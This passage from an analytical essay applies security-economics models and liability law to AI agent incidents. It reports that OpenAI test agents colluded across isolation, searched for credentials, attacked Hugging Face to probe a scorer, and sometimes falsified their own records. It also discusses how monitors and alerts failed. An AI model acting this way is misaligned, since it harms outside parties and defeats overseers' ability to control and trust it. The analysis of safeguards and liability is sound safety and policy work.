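The test tasks are closer to the total-effort model. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Each task without a valid solution gave more agents a reason to look for an improper one, so removing half of these tasks would probably have reduced the pressure without ending it. The test's creators had not made any tasks impossible on purpose, but it can be hard to tell whether someone can exploit a given flaw.

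Taken together, the layers are closer to best shot, because one layer that held completely could have been enough. If each layer is as strong as its weakest gap, and the whole system is as strong as its best layer, then

F = max over layers of (min over gaps within the layer).

Under this formula, OpenAI could have prevented the breach by closing every gap in any one layer, while small repairs spread over all eight might have achieved nothing. But no company can know in advance that a layer has no gaps. A more realistic formula multiplies the layers' probabilities of failure. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time.

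Independence among the layers matters as much as independence among deployers. If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Suppose each layer's failure rate stays at 10%, but a common cause defeats all three 2% of the time. The chance that all three fail then rises to about 2%, a roughly twentyfold increase. OpenAI concludes that companies need overlapping, independent controls.

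Several of OpenAI's own layers of protection could fail for the same reason. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products and gave the models lighter instructions about staying within bounds. The barriers that separated the agents from each other and from the internet also relied on the same internal service. The agents therefore had fewer separate barriers to overcome than a diagram of the test environment would have shown.

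The agents also tried to tamper with their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found successful falsification, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders rely on. The two may have looked at different records. If an agent can alter what its monitors see, monitoring fails for the same reason as containment.

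OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These claims come from the company whose safeguards failed, and it made them after it knew what to look for. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it.

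An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an account of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The best-shot model describes detection only if the best detector is connected to a person or program that will end the test. OpenAI says it now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

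The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. If METR is right, protecting the answers better would have done little to remove the motive. On either account, the unsolvable tasks were one cause of the attack.

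METR's evidence has limits too. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying the week from 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

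### Which parties to count

So far each layer has counted as a party. The incident looks different if the parties are agents, developers or deployers.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. If the agents were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of starting an attack, there would be a 70% chance of at least one doing so. On that view, the main way to reduce the risk is to run fewer agents.

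The agents were far from independent, however. They ran on a small number of models, many had the same kind of impossible task, and they read one another's messages. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of parties. If every pair among n parties has a correlation of ρ, the average of their behaviour varies as much as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent parties. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 agents count as about ten, and with 0.5 they count as two. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the fact that well over half the agents on the message board joined the attack suggests that it was high.

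The agents' work also combined in more than one way. The search for credentials was best shot for the attackers, because once one agent found a credential, all the others could use it. This meant that a single failure was enough to expose everyone else. Other parts of the attack resembled total effort, with hundreds of agents dividing up the work and some risking failure at their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group learn. METR judges that together they reached results that none could have reached alone.

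Restraint by a single agent had almost no effect. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. The attack went ahead without it. Preventing the attack would have required better behaviour from nearly all the agents, which training can achieve.

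For this reason, the developer is often a more useful unit of analysis than the agent. One change in OpenAI's training could have altered the behaviour of all 1,200 agents, so the best-shot model applies within one developer. The rule changes again when several models share an environment, because one model willing to attack can find credentials and pass them to the rest. In OpenAI's account, the research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol then used some of what it found.

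Counting safeguards within the firm is most useful to OpenAI, which controlled six of the eight layers, wholly or in part, and had to decide where to direct its effort. Hugging Face could repair its own systems and cancel exposed credentials, but it had no influence over how OpenAI or any other laboratory ran its tests. For Hugging Face, the relevant parties are the deployers that run capable agents, and a failure by any one of them is enough to cause harm.

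## Liability, minimum standards and insurance under each rule

Hugging Face cannot supervise other companies' tests, but a court can make those companies pay for the damage they cause. Courts mostly apply one of two rules. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires, known as due care. Both rules give a deployer a reason to consider losses to others, but which works better depends on how the parties' care combines.

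### Charging the party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Under total effort, firm A supplies all the care in the three-deployer example. It supplies 3.00 rather than the 4.09 that would be best for the group, because it ignores B's and C's losses from a failure. Varian shows that a fine can raise care to the best level for the group. Whenever the system fails, the party with the lowest unit cost of care pays a fine equal to everyone else's losses.

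With two parties, of which party 1 has the lower cost, the fine is v₂ and party 1's expected payoff is

P(F)v₁ − (1 − P(F))v₂ − c₁x₁.

Varian's paper has a plus sign in front of the fine, which would reward party 1 for every failure. This must be a misprint, because the condition he derives from it holds only with the minus sign:

(v₁ + v₂)P′(F) = c₁.

That is also the condition for the social optimum. In the example, A's fine is 2, the combined losses of B and C, so its payoff is 1 − 3e^(−x) − 0.05x, which is highest at x = ln(3/0.05) = 4.09. Safety rises from 0.95 to 0.983, and A expects to pay only about 0.03 in fines because the system rarely fails.

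Strict liability gives the same money to the victims. B then ends up with 1 whether the system works or fails, so it has no reason to take care. This does no harm here because B takes no care at the optimum either. But Varian calls the result delicate. A large enough payment could tempt a party to seek harm, and each failure might bring many claimants who all ask for the maximum.

Liability must also fall on the right party. Suppose C owes the damages instead of A. A and B now receive full compensation for any failure, so they take no care, and C has to supply all of it at ten times A's cost. C stops at ln(3/0.5) = 1.79, where safety is 0.83, below the 0.95 the group had without liability. Lawyers call the party that should pay the "least-cost avoider". Varian cites the legal economist Steven Shavell, who points out that the least-cost avoider doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances,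 one of which is total effort.

Under the best-shot rule the optimum is the same, so the same fine on A works. The fine also determines which firm protects the system. If B were protecting it at 1.61, A would expect to pay 0.40 in fines and would do better to take over from B.

### A due-care standard for the weakest link

Strict liability fails under the weakest-link rule, where everyone has to take care. If C must compensate A and B for any failure, A and B each end up with 1 whatever happens, so they stop taking care. The lowest level of care is then zero, and the system always fails, however careful C is.

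Fines paid to the state would avoid this, because no firm would receive compensation. But if each firm's fine equalled the other firms' losses, the group could settle at any common level from 0 to 1.79, not necessarily the optimum of 1.39.

Varian's solution is negligence, with due care set at the optimum, x*. Suppose party 2 meets the standard and party 1 does not. Party 1 then owes party 2's losses when the system fails, so its payoff is

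P(x₁)v₁ − (1 − P(x₁))v₂ − c₁x₁.

The paper misprints the same sign here. Another unit of care changes party 1's payoff by (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁) − c₁. At the optimum, (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) equals c₁ + c₂, and P′ is larger at lower levels of care. Below x*, another unit therefore raises party 1's payoff by more than c₂, so party 1 adds care until it reaches the standard. It stops there because care above party 2's level has no effect.

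For A, B and C, the standard is 1.39. If C stayed at 0.69 while the others complied, the system would fail half the time and C would owe 2 at each failure, so its payoff would fall from 0.15 to −0.85. Complying gives it 0.06, so it complies. Safety rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and the total net benefit from 0.98 to 1.21, but C is still worse off than without the standard. C will therefore resist unless the law requires it to comply or A and B compensate it.

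Varian notes that many other equilibria remain, and he values the standard as a focal point, an obvious level on which the parties can converge. In this example, damages also give each firm a reason to take care when the others take none. If all three firms took no care and C alone moved to 1.39, it would spend 0.69 and the system would still fail, but the two negligent firms would owe C its loss of 1. C would end up with 0.31 instead of nothing. A or B would gain even more by making the same move, so the group would not stay at zero as long as negligent firms can pay.

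A court would have to estimate C's costs fairly well, because if it set the standard above about 1.59, C would do better to give up its agent than to comply.

Some harms are better handled without a common standard. Grossklags and colleagues warn that if a threat follows the best-shot rule, a company that demands full protection from every employee wastes resources, and staff may come to ignore the policy. A common standard can be even worse in the weakest-target model, where an attacker always succeeds against the least protected party. If ten deployers each spend exactly 2 on a required precaution, they all tie for least protected and each loses 10. The total cost is 120, compared with 10 if one unprotected decoy draws the attack.

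### What due care could mean for an agent

A judge needs a standard that somebody can check after an incident. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that guidance for each party cover only the layers that party controls. It also stresses fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, such as a list of permitted tools that no injected text can override. A court can much more easily establish whether such a limit existed than whether an employee read a request before approving it.

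The Forum also describes a proposed rule that may suit higher-risk uses. It would forbid any agent from combining the three abilities used in the Forum's example of an email attack: reading untrusted content, seeing private data and communicating with the outside. An investigator could check this from the agent's configuration. But if the rule applied to everyone, it would ban ordinary email assistants, including ones whose owners watch them closely.

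The Forum says established security standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are still relevant to the infrastructure around agents. But it says existing frameworks were not designed for the new problems agents pose, and the field still needs standard tests of how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks. Until such tests exist, courts will probably have to decide much of what counts as due care case by case.

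### Care and the number of agents

A firm that meets a due-care standard owes nothing for the harm its agents still cause, so it has no reason to limit how many it runs, even if each one poses some risk to other people.

A model by Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, helps to show how much this can matter. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

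(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d.

θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ is the severity of a breach. The probability of a breach is α/(α + d), which rises with deployment, α, and falls with security spending, d. Capability raises both the benefit and the damage, because the model covers firms that give more capable systems broader access before their controls can contain them. For every 1 that a breach costs the firm, it also costs outsiders e.

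Choi bases λ on average breach costs by industry but intends the results as illustrations, not estimates. In the table, θ and μ are both 2, deployment is an index, and the last column applies his formula to the same inputs.

| Industry | Outsiders' loss for each 1 the firm loses | Deployment the firm chooses | Best level if a regulator controls deployment only | Best level if it also controls security spending |
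|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Industrial | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Financial services | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Healthcare | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Firms deploy too many agents in every row of the table. In financial services, the best level of deployment for society is about twice as high if the regulator can raise security spending as well as limit deployment, so limiting agents is a poor substitute for making them safer.

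By the same formula, if a negligence rule made the financial firm spend the socially best amount on security for each unit of deployment, the firm would still choose a deployment of 1.65, because outsiders would bear their share of the remaining losses. Strict liability for those losses would reduce deployment to 0.53. For harms that grow with total use, such as traffic from millions of agents, a due-care standard therefore also needs a charge or a limit on use.

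### Deployers who cannot pay, cannot be found or live abroad

Damages deter a deployer only if it expects to pay them. Suppose C can pay at most K when the system fails. If C ignores the standard of 1.39 and chooses the lower level that maximizes its payoff, it gets 0.153 − 0.5 ln(1 + K). Complying gives it 0.057, which is better once K exceeds about 0.21. That is about a tenth of the 2 that C would owe, so a negligence rule can deter even fairly poor deployers. Even a small threat is effective because C escapes all liability by meeting the standard.

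A fine under total effort has no such threshold. If A could pay only 0.5 of its fine of 2, it would stop at 3.40 instead of 4.09.

The same calculation applies when victims often fail to identify the deployer. If C can pay in full, victims need to identify it in about 11% of failures. However, the effects of limited funds and missed identification multiply. If C can pay only half the damages and victims identify it one time in five, it expects to pay 0.2 per failure and its care level drops back to about 0.88.

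Many real deployers would fall below these thresholds. The OpenClaw scans found tens of thousands of internet addresses but did not identify the people behind them, and the users curl banned could return under new accounts. A hobbyist may also have far too little money to pay for the damage a hijacked agent can do. In the PocketOS case, it was clear which company ran the agent, but PocketOS's founder blamed the cloud provider, so a court would first have to decide who had taken too little care.

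A bond deals with the inability to pay by collecting the money in advance. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes combining a bond with a computing licence that the hardware enforces. People affected by an agent would contribute for or against its operation, and the agent would receive computing time only while it had enough net support. Deployers that stayed within the approved limits would have their liability capped. An agent without a licence would stop, even if nobody knew who owned it.

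Chandra and colleagues concede that self-interest may not lead a commercial platform to adopt such a scheme. They expect adoption mainly where a regulator requires it, where users own the platform, or where a laboratory uses it as an internal control. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm and have no solution yet for an agent that manipulates the people who vote on it. The bond is the easiest part to use separately. In the three-deployer example, a bond of 0.22 would be enough to make C comply if victims could always identify C.

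Product law partly addresses the problem of holding deployers abroad liable. Under the EU's revised rules, a claimant who cannot reach the manufacturer can turn to the importer, then the authorised representative, the fulfilment service and finally the distributor, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. This gives the claimant someone to sue inside the EU. But these options depend on a product being sold, so they probably do not help a person harmed by an agent that a foreign firm runs for its own purposes.

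### Payments that firms agree among themselves

The firms might avoid the courts if those who gain from extra care paid those who lose. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee at once that all parties take the best level of care, that all join voluntarily and that the scheme needs no outside money. A party that stays out still benefits from the care of those who join, so it won't pay much to join.

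A and B gain 0.33 and C loses only 0.10, so A and B seem able to compensate C easily, but each might hope that the other will pay. In the table, one firm leaves the scheme and the other two agree on the level that is best for them jointly. The firm that left then matches that level if it would gain by doing so. If C leaves, A and B have no reason to go above C's 0.69.

| Firm that leaves | Level of care that results | Its payoff outside | Its payoff inside, before payments | Most it would pay to stay |
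|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05 | 0.598 | 0.681 | 0.083 |
| B | 1.29 | 0.467 | 0.473 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.153 | 0.057 | Must receive 0.097 |

Together, A and B would pay at most 0.089, and C needs 0.097. The scheme fails because they are 0.008 short, although it would raise the group's total by 0.23. B contributes almost nothing because A would pay C to take more care even without B's help.

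Naghizadeh and Liu's weakest-link example uses identical parties and a smooth approximation to the minimum. A parameter ρ controls how close the approximation is, and every scheme needs outside money once the number of parties exceeds e^ρ × 2^(1−ρ). That first happens with three parties at ρ = 1, ten at ρ = 5 and 44 at ρ = 10. Under the strict minimum, identical parties don't need payments, because their best equilibrium is already optimal. The trouble for A, B and C comes from their unequal costs.

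The theorem rules out a scheme that works in every case, but schemes can still work in particular cases. In some of Naghizadeh and Liu's total-effort cases, a party that leaves has to start protecting itself because the others stop, and voluntary schemes then work. A small public subsidy would also be enough for A, B and C.

### Conditions on access and exclusion

The owner of the shared ordering system can change these incentives by refusing credentials to firms that do not meet the standard. C would then accept 1.39 without any payment, since 0.06 is better than losing the system. The owner does not need to sue C, estimate its wealth or find it after an accident.

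*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should decide whether an agent may use a person's account on a platform. If the platform decides alone, it can keep out dangerous agents, but it can also block useful ones to protect its own business. Users and agent makers then invest less in automation because the platform might shut them out later. If the user decides, that problem shrinks, but agent makers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people.

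Zhang and Xu favour certification. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse an agent just for being automated if the agent had the user's revocable permission, kept auditable records, limited its requests and met security requirements, among other conditions. The platform could still refuse agents that did not meet these conditions. In their simulations, this arrangement does better than both alternatives, but the simulations are only illustrations with chosen parameters. Certification also needs continued checks, because a deployer can widen an agent's permissions after the agent passes.

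Another option is to exclude C. A and B would then have an optimum of 2.08 and a total payoff of 1.23, slightly more than the 1.21 that all three share at their own optimum. Without a standard, A and B would settle at 1.61 and get a total of 1.20, compared with 0.83 for all three. If C could run a separate system that was just as useful to it, it would still get 0.15 and nobody would be worse off.

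A small supplier may lose its business if it cannot reach its customers' ordering system. Exclusion also leaves C as careless as before, so it protects the firms that excluded C but not strangers whom C's agent can still reach by sending emails or publishing software.

### Safer defaults and cheaper care

Liability makes C pay for more care, but a developer can instead lower the cost of that care. If a ready-made sandbox cut C's unit cost from 0.5 to 0.25, the best equilibrium would rise to 1.39 without a legal standard.

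| | No intervention | Due-care standard | C's cost of care halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care taken by each | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Probability of safe operation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C's payoff | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Total payoff | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.56 |

The last column leaves out the cost of developing the sandbox, but a developer can spread that cost over all its customers. C would welcome the change. The firms might still get stuck at a lower level if they doubted one another, so a standard could remain useful as a focal point.

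A subsidy that pays half of C's costs would produce the same care, but it would cost the payer 0.35, more than the 0.33 that A and B gain. Paying C 0.10 on condition that it meets the standard is much cheaper, provided somebody can verify that it does. Where firms' decisions depend on how many of their partners are protected, helping a few firms may be enough to lead the rest to protect themselves.

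It is less certain that developers will choose safe defaults on their own. They ship the product before deployers choose their settings, and in Varian's sequential game a party that moves first under total effort may leave the work to others. A developer with a unit cost of 0.06 would leave the work to a deployer with a unit cost of 0.2, as A left it to B at those costs.

If the developer is fined 1 for each failure, an amount equal to the deployer's loss, it switches from supplying no care to supplying 3.51 units, because its payoff is 0.73 with that care and 0.60 without any. Safety rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Liability can therefore lead a developer to ship the safer default, so liability and safe defaults are not really alternatives.

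A default setting protects only the users who keep it, so it has to be convenient enough that most users do. OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from its owner's machine by default, but thousands of owners have exposed it to the internet.

### When insurance replaces protection

In Grossklags and colleagues' model, the only insurance is self-insurance, such as backups. Players can choose it over protection even when protection would be much cheaper for the group.

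Suppose three deployers under total effort each face an expected loss of 10 and can protect themselves at a cost of 1. If the other two rely on backups instead, a firm that protects itself pays 1 and still expects to lose 6.67, so it would prefer backups at any price below 7.67. If all three protected themselves, each firm's total cost would be only 1.

The waste can be greater under best shot. If 100 firms each face an expected loss of 10, and protection costs 30 while backups cost 5, each firm buys backups. Together they spend 500, although one firm could have protected them all for 30.

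Grossklags and colleagues cite Ehrlich and Becker's (1972) result that market insurance, a policy bought from an insurance company, is a substitute for self-insurance but a complement to protection. That is plausible for agents only if careful deployers pay lower premiums. At 0.69, C would expect to owe damages of 1.00 under the due-care standard, so an insurer that could see C's settings would charge at least that much to cover the liability. At 1.39, the expected damages are zero, and C would choose to comply. If the insurer charged every customer the same premium, C would buy the policy and go back to 0.69.

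Compulsory insurance could also help victims when the deployer has no money. But the insurer would have to inspect permissions that an internet scan cannot detect, and it might refuse the least careful deployers or charge more than they can afford. Pricing is harder when many customers run the same model, because one flaw can cause a large share of the claims at once.

### What European law covers

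The EU has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove fault, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

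As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted legislation implementing the directive, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Countries may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it, but the drafts already interpret the text differently.

The directive fits the best-shot rule fairly well. A manufacturer can stay liable for missing patches and weak cybersecurity while the software remains under its control, and one good patch protects every customer who installs it. Compensating consumers in full also weakens incentives very little, since consumers can rarely make the software safer themselves.

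The directive fits the shared ordering system badly. It does not cover the loss of data used only for work, so the rental firms that lost bookings at PocketOS probably could not claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the directive to companies that sell agents under their own brand, and finds them liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear losses from its AI agent.

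Careless deployers mostly avoid liability as manufacturers too. A firm that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, but a firm that gives its own agent too many permissions has not sold anything. Its liability depends on national law, where negligence is the more natural rule. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in those national rules. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025, and expects that proving a malfunction and deciding who is responsible under Maltese law will take complex, case-by-case analysis.

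The incidents of 2026 reopened the question. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the MEP Brando Benifei discuss the gaps that the withdrawal left. People are also debating who is responsible for harm during testing. This debate matters for the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because a company running an internal test has not necessarily put a product on the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back. One Green MEP argued that "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

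The EU's AI Act works more like a minimum standard. It sets duties in advance, with stricter ones for systems that could cause more harm, although the EU has delayed some of them. Such duties can bind a firm that could never pay damages, but only if a regulator knows the firm exists.

### Large developers and careless deployers

Two Californian laws from 2025 differ widely in whom they cover. Senate Bill 53 puts its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally demanding models. Assembly Bill 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. A small shop whose AI agent has more access than it needs is far outside the first law but within the second. Assembly Bill 316 rules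 out that one defence but does not specify how much care the shop should have taken.

The practical case for targeting developers is strong because they are few, known to regulators and usually able to pay. When a developer changes a default, the change reaches deployers that no court could find. It also costs deployers almost nothing, which matters most for firms like C.

But a developer often cannot see which credentials a customer has given an agent, let alone what they give access to. It also cannot protect people who run open-weight models on their own machines and remove the safeguards. Stricter defaults for everyone may burden skilled users who already isolate their agents. And if the developer had to compensate every deployer in full, deployers would lose their reason to be careful, as A and B did when C owed them damages.

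Shared liability can reduce that last problem. A developer could owe damages for defects in its product, while a deployer that failed to take due care would bear its own losses and pay for those it caused others. Varian notes that a negligence rule can produce the best level of care under total effort, weakest link, or any other way the parties' care combines, so legislators would not have to classify every harm before using one. They would still have to define due care for a shop with one agent and no security staff. A law that makes a large developer publish its safety plans does not change that shop's settings unless the plans also change the product the shop buys.
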